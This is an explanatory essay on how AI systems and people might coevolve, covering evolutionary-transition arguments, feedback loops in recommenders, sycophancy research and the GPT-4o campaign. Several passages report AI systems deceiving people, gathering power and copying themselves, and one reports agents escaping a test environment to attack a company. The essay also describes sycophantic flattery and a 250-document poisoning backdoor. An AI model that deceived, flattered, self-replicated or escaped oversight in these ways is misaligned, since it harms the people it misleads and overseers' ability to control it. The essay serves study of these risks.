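In 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg published a second version of the argument in the journal PNAS, based on a comparison with plant and animal cells. Around two billion years ago, two kinds of microbe began to live together. One became the main part of the cell, with the nucleus that holds most of its genes. The other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have lost nearly all their genes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg suggest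 that people could one day provide reproduction and energy for a combined system, with AI as its centre of information.

They see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people marry and what jobs and schooling they get, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. They also mention a feedback loop in which people train AI systems that then affect people's behaviour. None of these amounts to inheritance. A dating app can affect which two people have a child, but the child doesn't grow up to use a descendant of that app.

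Hochberg told the Santa Fe Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost autonomy in many earlier transitions, which produced more stable forms of life. This is true of cells, but it is little evidence of whether the parts were better off. Unlike a mitochondrion, which has no interests, a person who loses the ability to make decisions has lost something, even if the combined system is very stable. The institute's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg also want people to study past transitions to steer this one and keep their agency.

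People can also become more dependent on AI without control shifting to it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes evolving into a single unit from thinking as one, which the comparison with cells treats as the same thing. Selection can produce a unit that doesn't think as one, and a person and a machine could think together without reproducing together. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system is an outside support because it has no part in the driver's memory of the journey or reasons for making it. Shi would count a person and an AI as one thinking system only if they jointly kept and revised memories over time, used them for many different purposes, and stayed answerable to the person's goals. He finds that nobody has shown this for any current system.

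### Tools, partners and offspring

Rainey and Hochberg acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with cells. Both of the ancient microbes were already reproducing on their own before they combined, but people made AI. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) addresses this difference, using "autogenic" to mean that the new partner comes from within the lineage it later joins.

Living things produce new parts all the time, but hardly any become partners. A duplicated gene stays in the cell, and a beaver's dam stays in the beaver's surroundings. But Rainey points out that a few tumours have escaped the animals they arose in and have evolved as separate lineages ever since, including one that spreads between dogs and another that spreads between Tasmanian devils. So part of an individual can begin to evolve separately, and Rainey argues that it could also be drawn back into its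 makers' reproduction.

Rainey describes three ways AI might become involved in human evolution. In one, large AI systems last a long time and affect how people live, but don't reproduce. Developers retrain them, and each version keeps what the last one learned. These systems could change which people have children, as cities and farming did, but people and AI would leave no joint offspring. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description.

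Another route begins with AI systems that copy themselves, with variations, and evolve as a population. They might then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did, if each side did better with the other. The interests of people and AI could also diverge, and each would need ways to punish or avoid partners that cheated. In the remaining route, the one from 2023, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate, since the pair of person and AI would have a line of descent from the start.

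Only self-copying AI and inherited AI could produce a composite that evolves. Lasting systems that don't reproduce could come close if, for example, institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. But Rainey largely excludes such systems unless the composite itself reproduces.

He also applies the idea to companies, which compete but don't normally have offspring. If a company stored its routines, training and decision methods in software, it could copy them into a new branch, hire new people, and produce a second company much like the first. The delivery company might open in another city with the same dispatch and hiring programs but entirely new staff. Competition would then favour the combinations that copied themselves most reliably, and the people in them would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the software. This seems the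 most plausible of Rainey's cases, because companies can open new branches much faster than people can raise a new generation. It would also go beyond Alchian's selection among firms, in which successful firms survive and others copy them badly.

If a composite of people and AI did begin to evolve, having built it would not guarantee people control over it. Selection would favour whatever arrangement left the most descendants, and the AI might be the part best placed to coordinate the whole. Rainey suggests that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. His warning is about what could follow, and is not evidence that such a transition has begun. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from his institute, presents the 2026 paper as a way of recognising one.

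### AI that evolves apart from people

Other researchers fear that AI won't need a human partner. Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection, and that the systems that spread will tend to be bad for people. He expects competition to push companies and armies to adopt whichever AI agents give them an advantage. Those agents may take over human jobs, deceive others when it benefits them, and gather power. He calls such agents selfish in the biologist's sense that their behavior spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they have feelings.

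Hendrycks thought this improved on earlier arguments about dangerous AI, many of which started from one very powerful system whose training had gone wrong. He thought predictions that depended on such accidents were too fragile. He argued that competition among many systems could produce the same danger without anyone making a particular mistake. He compared the result to an invasive species, and thought people might survive it as a second-class species.

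In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a similar case in PNAS. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is a Belgian pioneer of AI research, and Szathmáry helped create the theory of major evolutionary transitions that Rainey also uses. They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can evolve by selection. According to their abstract in The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

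They think AI could evolve much faster than animals do. A copy of an AI model has everything the original learned, whereas a blacksmith's children aren't born with his muscles. Designers can also improve a model deliberately, without waiting for a lucky mutation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that announced the paper, reports that the three researchers want AI reproduction to stay under absolute, central human control.

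*Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of evolving robots, had already proposed something similar for machines with bodies. Robots would reproduce only in a few centres, where people could count them, test them and shut the process down with a "kill switch". This is easier to arrange for robots, which need factories, than for software, which needs only a computer with enough memory.

### Dogs and feral machines

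The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI develops through a kind of selection, but deny that all selection makes things selfish. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the friendly and obedient ones, and companies likewise keep the AI models that are helpful and do what users ask. On this view, even fierce competition between companies could produce tamer AI, because customers don't want an assistant that disobeys them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that advanced AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

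Boudry wrote in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's breeder and ecosystem scenarios resemble his own distinction between domestication and blind evolution. In his July 2026 commentary in PNAS, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but called their assessment of how close it is "overstated".

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Breeders judge an animal by what they can see, and developers similarly have to judge complicated AI systems by how they behave in tests, which can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

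Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing what was going on inside their dogs. He concedes that this carries some risk. But a bad dog can bite only the people near it, while a company may run the same AI model for millions of users at once. Breeding has also harmed the dogs themselves. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for appearance and changing the face also changed the airways.

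The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues believe that an AI able to deceive people could gain leverage over them and use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to copy itself. Boudry denies that present systems deceive in the relevant sense. A moth whose wings imitate an owl's eyes passes on more of its genes if the trick works. He argues that the future of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody, and that the model only imitates deception, as it might imitate being in love.

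This point holds better for a single conversation than for training. If the people who rate a model's answers approve of a convincing falsehood, training strengthens whatever produced it, and later versions may keep it. Training rewards approval, not survival, so it doesn't give the model a wild animal's drives. But the lack of a selfish motive doesn't help the people the falsehood misleads.

Müller and colleagues rest much of their case on the precautionary principle, which holds that people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He thinks excessive fear held back nuclear power, for example, so that more people died from the smoke of coal and other fuels. But he accepts that irreversible catastrophes may warrant special caution, and he endorses a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents. In practice,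 they therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, and mostly about how soon such agents could appear and how much regulation the danger justifies in the meantime.

### The conditions that AI systems meet today

AI models already satisfy Lewontin's conditions in a weak form. They differ from one another. When a developer publishes a model, other people train it further, and the new versions keep most of what the original had learned. More popular models leave more descendants. But people do nearly all the copying, for their own reasons, so this is much closer to dog breeding than to natural selection.

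Müller and colleagues point to signs that this could change. They cite two preprints, which are papers not yet reviewed by other scientists. In the first, from 2025, AI systems copied themselves without human intervention. In the second, from 2026, language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues say that evolution did not produce these abilities. A reader of Boudry's article raised a case from outside the laboratory, in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is alarming for other reasons, but to evolve, the escaped agents would also have to leave copies that differed from one another, and the differences would have to persist and affect how many further copies each one left.

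Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn this into a checklist for regulators. An inspector would ask five things about an AI system:

- Can it start new copies of itself?
- Do its instructions, memories or tools persist from one copy to the next?
- Can it change them, for instance by rewriting its own code?
- Does something, such as income or high scores, favour some versions over others?
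- Can it reach the outside world, through web browsers, rented computers or robots?

An ordinary chatbot that can't start another chatbot lacks the first property. An agent with a budget for renting computers and permission to rewrite its own instructions might have all five, even if it were no cleverer than the chatbot. Rana and Singh mention a recent system that has two of them because it improves its own instructions, skills and memory while running. They want developers to keep records of descent for such agents, as breeders do for pedigree animals, and to forbid the agents to acquire computing power on their own.

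Households with AI are much further from evolving as units. They differ in which assistants they have and what those assistants know about them. AI may affect how many children people have, though this would be hard to show. But almost nothing is inherited. Children mostly get whatever assistant is on sale when they are old enough to want one, and its supplier changes it for everybody at once. In the household example, this is close to the case in which X stays at 50%.

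### Whether control over copying is enough

Boudry and his critics agree that a great deal depends on who controls reproduction. People who control copying can end a lineage by no longer copying it. But early farmers chose which wheat seed to plant for more than a thousand years without knowing what they were selecting for, and the crop changed in ways they hadn't planned.

Developers of AI understand selection better than that, but they are under pressure too. Suppose two companies each control every copy of their own models, and each could breed a safer model that is slightly less useful. If customers prefer the more useful model and only one company breeds for safety, that company loses business. Both may therefore end up breeding for usefulness, much as both insurers dropped their reviews. Both companies still control copying, but neither can afford to control what succeeds. Their customers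 largely determine that, without intending to.

Central control would remove this pressure by putting one authority in charge of all the copying. It would be very hard to establish now, because people have downloaded openly published models millions of times and no authority can recall those copies. It would also give that authority the power that worried Rainey. If children learned from AI systems and relied on them, a government that decided which systems could reproduce would also be deciding a good deal about the children.

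## How do AI systems and their users change each other?

Customers help determine which AI models succeed, and using those models influences what customers later want. Both effects can happen within weeks. Researchers have measured each effect, but rarely both in the same study. It is often hard to tell which wants a person had before the system that serves those wants existed.

### Choices that become training data

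*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that runs through most online platforms. The paper concentrates on recommenders, programs that suggest posts, products, routes or answers. People choose among the suggestions, and the platform trains the recommender on records of their choices. The retrained recommender then makes the next suggestions. The delivery company's dispatch program works in the same way, using riders' times to make predictions that then pressure them to hurry.

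Librarians and advertisers influenced people's choices long before computers did. Pedreschi and colleagues think recommender systems differ partly because they fit their suggestions to each person and leave a record of every suggestion and response. Companies can also retrain them quickly, with little human oversight.

The loop can increase the variety of what each person buys while reducing the variety of what the group buys. Suppose ten readers each buy two books a year that none of the others buys, for a total of 20 titles. Their bookshop then starts to recommend whatever similar customers bought. Each reader now buys three different books a year, but they all choose from the same five bestsellers, so the number of titles sold falls from 20 to 5. Pedreschi and colleagues report that recommenders in online shops may have this kind of effect.

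They also admit that almost nobody has observed the whole loop. Researchers would need to know what a platform recommended at each step, how users responded, and how retraining then changed the recommender. Platforms rarely release such data, so the few studies of the full loop rely heavily on models and simulations. In one simulation, police officers go each day to the district with the highest predicted crime. They find more crime there because they patrol there, and their reports raise the prediction for the next day. The simulated crime map eventually looks nothing like the historical one. The researchers could correct this by making the program discount crimes that the extra patrols had discovered.

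### A feed that copies demand

The simplest version of the loop needs only one equation. Imagine a video feed in which some of the videos show people arguing. Demand for these videos is the share of the feed that users would choose to fill with them. People get used to what they see, so demand depends on the share *s* that the feed already contains:

demand = 0.2 + 0.6*s*.

Every month the platform sets the share equal to the previous month's demand. If the share starts at 0.20, demand is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.32. The next month's share is therefore 0.32, which raises demand to 0.392, and then to about 0.435 the month after. The gap between the share and 0.50 shrinks by 40% each month. The share settles at 0.50 because demand at that share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.50, which is also 0.50. A share that started at 0.80 would fall to the same level.

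Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the general mathematics. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their notation, *θ* stands for the settings of a model and *D*(*θ*) for the data that people produce when that model is in use. The loss *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) measures the model's error on a piece of data *Z*. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it helps to bring about:

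PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*), with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a company uses. Here *θ* appears twice, because changing the model also changes the data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model, as with the feed at 0.50. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, and a stable model is not necessarily optimal.

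Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their condition is

*ε* < *γ*/*β*,

where *ε* is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss: *γ* is its minimum curvature, and *β* limits how fast its slope can change. If the loss is the squared error, both are 2, so *ε* has to be less than 1. It is 0.6 for the video feed, which therefore settles. If demand moved by more than the share did, any departure from the balance would grow each month until the feed contained only arguments or none.

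Other loops go back and forth forever. Suppose a navigation app predicts a jam on a road and every driver avoids it. The road is empty, so the next day the app recommends it, every driver takes it, and there is a jam. Whether the app predicts a jam or a clear road, it will be wrong, and retraining only swaps one mistake for the other. Real drivers don't all follow the app, but in 2017 several apps sent so many of them off crowded highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents couldn't get out of their driveways.

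### Which number users want

The feed's operators might say that users want 0.50, since at that point the feed contains exactly as many arguments as users demand. A critic might say 0.20, which is users' demand when the feed contains no arguments. A pollster who asked users at the start would have found 0.32.

The match at 0.50 is weak evidence about users' tastes. If demand were 0.05 + 0.9*s*, so that people had almost no taste for arguments before the feed showed them any, the feed would also settle at 0.50. It would settle there too if users wanted half their videos to be arguments no matter what they saw. An engineer who looked only at the settled feed couldn't tell these three groups of users apart. The engineer would have to change the share of arguments for some randomly chosen users and measure how far their demand moved.

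Users are also hardest to predict at 0.50. Suppose that on each visit a user either wants an argument or doesn't, and that the program's estimate of the chance that they do equals the share of arguments in the feed. At 0.50 the estimate is off by one half every time, so the average squared error is 0.25. If the feed showed no arguments, the program would estimate zero and be wrong about the 20% of users who wanted one, for an average squared error of 0.20. If it showed only arguments, the program would estimate one and be wrong about the 20% who didn't want one, for the same error. The stable feed therefore has the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that predictions can match the outcomes they cause and still have the greatest possible performative risk. A program that minimised its long-run error would push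 users towards one extreme or the other, even though nobody had asked it to change them.

The equation describes these users better than any of the three numbers, because each number is only their response to one particular feed. Choosing among feeds requires another test. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, so the platform could let users try several feeds, each for a while, and then ask which one they would go back to. This test is imperfect, since using a feed may change the person judging it, but it is better than relying on the last month's clicks.

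*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that research on performative prediction treats predictions' influence on what they predict as a technical problem to solve. It argues that all applied machine learning has this influence, and that institutions should respond with continual oversight instead of looking for an equilibrium. It cites a famous case from finance, in which traders adopted a formula for pricing options and market prices then moved closer to those the formula predicted. The objection is fair if somebody takes stability as a sign that all is well, because retraining can stop changing the model without users being better off.

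### Learning a bias from a machine

The video feed example assumes that people move towards what a system shows them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested a similar idea about people's judgements, in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and the program classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

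The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If 53% of labels are "sad" but the labels are otherwise random, nothing in the faces helps to predict them, so the most accurate policy is to answer "sad" every time and be right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a program on labels like these, and it always answered "sad". When they instead used correct labels with just enough switched to create the same 3% bias, the program's bias stayed at 3%.

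Another 50 people then judged the faces, seeing the program's answer only after giving their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they started seeing the program's answers, 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and 61.4% in the final round. This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (0.84 standard deviations). People who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no significant change.

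The label "AI" itself had an effect. When the researchers presented the program's answers as a person's, the proportion of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first round to 55.3% in the last. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it rose by a similar amount, from 49.0% to 54.6%.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked with several programs, one of which overstated the answer by about 25 points. Their own estimates rose by only 2 points (0.28 standard deviations), but the shift was larger in a follow-up where people spent longer with the biased program. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The accurate and biased programs influenced participants equally, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

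Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. A hundred participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing either these pictures or abstract patterns. Those who saw the pictures chose White men more often afterwards, while the patterns had no such effect.

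These experiments follow the loop from people to a program to other people. Nobody trained a second program on the last group's answers, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing. No independent team seems to have published a replication. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments with similar results, in which people paired with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly. The paper argues that biases therefore compound from one generation of models to the next. They could, but the video feed shows that a loop can amplify a preference and then stop. Developers can also correct the training data between rounds.

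### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Platforms usually measure demand by engagement, meaning replies, shares, clicks and time spent looking, but people can engage with something they would rather not have seen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) studied how often this happens by surveying 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers mixed these with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

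The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. If the anger scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about two thirds of the unranked ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Yet readers wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the others (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. In terms of the video feed example, the platform was following the engagement figure, which differed from the users' own answer.

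The researchers then ranked each person's tweets by stated preference. This removed much of the anger, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So ranking tweets by what people say they want, rather than by what they click on, may be better for them without being better for their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell a good deal and readers still saw tweets from the other side.

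The study measured only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Longer experiments have given mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant effect on hostility between parties. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the X feeds of more than a thousand volunteers for ten days. Those who saw fewer hostile political posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

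Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 on an experiment that assigned thousands of X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on some current issues, but people who switched off it did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. A chronological feed therefore reflects the algorithm's earlier influence on whom people follow, as well as their own preferences.

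### Conversations with Claude

A chatbot can respond to a person's beliefs and plans far more directly than a feed can. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The paper calls people disempowered if they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver isn't disempowered by that loss.

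Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another copy of Claude rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was stalking him, or write every message that a user sent to a romantic partner.

Severe potential for users to form false beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they regretted something they had done, often sending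 a message that Claude had drafted. Some said afterwards that "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs also scored above average, while those in which users regretted what they had done scored well below. Users apparently give lower ratings when they notice the harm. Training a model on these ratings might therefore encourage delusions that users enjoy, although it would discourage messages they regret.

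This need not happen in practice, because developers don't simply train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest didn't make such replies much more common, as one might expect from users' ratings, but it didn't make them much less common either.

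The ratings show what users approved of, but not whether they would have preferred a different reply. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' trust in AI had changed. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels.

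Experiments can separate these causes better. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. Sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or make up after a quarrel, but more inclined to trust and prefer the AI. Dohnány et al. argue that chatbots' agreeableness and people's own biases can reinforce each other over a long conversation, and in extreme cases bring on or prolong psychiatric illness. If so, this feedback can occur within a single conversation, without any retraining of the model.

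### Measuring a platform's power

Moritz Hardt, one of the computer scientists behind performative prediction, has also tried to measure how far a company can steer its users. *Performative Power* (2022), which he wrote with Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, defines a company's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in its users by any action open to it. If demand on the video platform is at 0.50, the platform could raise it to 0.80 by showing only arguments or lower it to 0.20 by showing none. Either action changes demand by 0.30, so the platform's performative power over demand is 0.30.

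The definition doesn't require judging whether users gain or lose, or defining the company's market, which lawyers often dispute in competition cases. In the paper's simple model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and a company has less when its users can leave for a rival. The video platform couldn't fill its feed with arguments if half its users would leave. The more performative power a company has, the more it can profit from changing people instead of only predicting them as they are.

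Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt later measured this power in web search. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results without indicating which searches it had changed. When it moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost roughly 40% of its clicks. A search company can therefore redirect many customers with a small change to its ranking, although the experiment measured clicks, not lasting changes in what people want.

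### How a small group can steer an algorithm

Users can also change a system on purpose by agreeing on what data to give it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt et al., 2023) studies a program that predicts freelancers' skills from their résumés. Suppose a group of freelancers all add the same rare mark, such as an unusual character, to their résumés and list the same skill. Because the program is trained to predict skills accurately, it will connect the mark with that skill if most of the marked résumés list it.

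Let *α* be the group's share of all résumés, and *ξ* the proportion of other résumés that contain the mark by chance. The group outnumbers everyone else who has the mark when

*α* > (1 − *α*)*ξ*.

Suppose 100 people in a pool of 100,000 résumés put the same mark in theirs and list the same chosen skill. If the mark appears by chance in one résumé in 10,000, about 10 outsiders will also have it. At least 100 of the roughly 110 marked résumés then list the chosen skill, so the group supplies most of the marked résumés with only 0.1% of the total. Hardt and his colleagues trained a language model more than 2,000 times on résumés from a freelancing site and found that groups of around 1% or less could often control how the model responded to their mark.

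That control is narrow, because the group decides how the program treats résumés with the mark but changes almost nothing about how it treats the rest. The company can also filter out the mark if it notices it. People who want to do harm can use the same method. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model.

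The #DeclineNow campaign tried something simpler, asking drivers for the American company DoorDash to refuse any order that paid less than seven dollars so that the company's program would have to offer more. As with the imagined riders who took turns declining orders, each driver could gain by quietly accepting a six-dollar order while the others refused.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

The best-known attempt by users to change an AI company's decision concerned GPT-4o, a model that users' ratings had already helped to shape. In April 2025, when GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, OpenAI withdrew an update to it because the update flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

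When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested within hours, many of them under the slogan #keep4o. Some preferred the old model's prose or had built their work around it, while others said they had lost a friend or a partner. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and the company soon restored it to their menus. It also made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints. Altman said OpenAI would track how much people used GPT-4o and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it.

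On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could mean several hundred thousand people. Users petitioned and protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then it also faced lawsuits from families who alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions or suicide.

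Users exercised real power in the August campaign. Thousands of people set out to reverse a company's decision and did so in a day. They succeeded partly because the concession was easy to make, since OpenAI still had the model and could charge for access. By February fewer people were asking for the model, and the lawsuits had made it harder to keep.

Users' dependence on GPT-4o probably made the campaign more effective. A subscriber who pays only for that model has good reason to cancel when it disappears, so their attachment makes a threat to leave more believable. Once the model is back, the same attachment keeps them paying. A novelist who liked the model's style could have switched to a competitor with some annoyance, but someone who regarded it as a partner could not. OpenAI may not know how many protesters were of each kind, and nobody outside the company does.

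The users had influence over OpenAI but little control. They couldn't set the terms on which GPT-4o came back or decide how long it stayed. OpenAI had never published the model's weights, so no one else could keep it running after the company stopped.

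## What happens where machines already trade, set prices and hire people?

The users who wanted GPT-4o back had time to organise because OpenAI's decision could wait a day. On a stock exchange, programs can start and end a crisis before anyone has time to write a complaint. Companies have also for years let programs set their prices, and since early 2026 a few programs have been paying people to run errands. In each case we can ask what people told the programs to do, what the programs did together, who noticed, and who could have intervened.

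### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took nearly five months to reconstruct what had happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of their summary, which begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against falling share prices. The company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

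The company used a program told only to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the company used human traders along with programs that also considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Traders were already nervous about Greek debt, and the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk by more than half since the morning. When the program started at 2:32, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and never hold much for long. They soon held about 3,300 contracts, and at 2:41 they began to sell. With few other buyers left, they sold largely to one another. In about the fifteen seconds before 2:45:28, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

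The selling program counted all of this as volume, so it sold faster. Suppose, to simplify, that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and that fast traders pass on each contract the program sells *k* more times. If the program sold *S* contracts in the last minute, it will next sell

0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + *k*)*S*).

If nobody resells the contracts, sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each contract changes hands five more times, they settle at about 1,960. If each changes hands eleven more times, every contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one the next minute, so sales keep growing until the buyers run out.

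By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, although the selling program kept running until about 2:51.

Individual shares went through a second crisis. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. The share price of Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

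Nobody had told any program to cause a crash, and most were trading as usual. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

### The argument over causes

According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed replied that its sale made up only about 1% of the day's trading and that it was one of some 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall. Its share looks larger when compared with selling by longer-term investors in the thirteen minutes before the pause. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts in that time, while all the longer-term investors who were selling sold about 80,000 in total.

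In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means trying to move the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied every order in the market, including those that never led to a trade, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. His orders to sell were so far from the current price that orders like them had almost no effect on later prices. The regulators' explanation did fit the data. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers evidence for a further cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line. When that trading breaks down, a large seller in one market has to rely on the buyers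 in that market alone.

These explanations can all be partly true, and nobody can test them by rerunning the afternoon without Sarao or without the 9% rule. The value of the pause is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades arrived up to 90 seconds late, and that the recovery began just after a reporting system started labeling them as late. Buyers may have returned because of the pause, the labels or both. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked but might be too short after major news.

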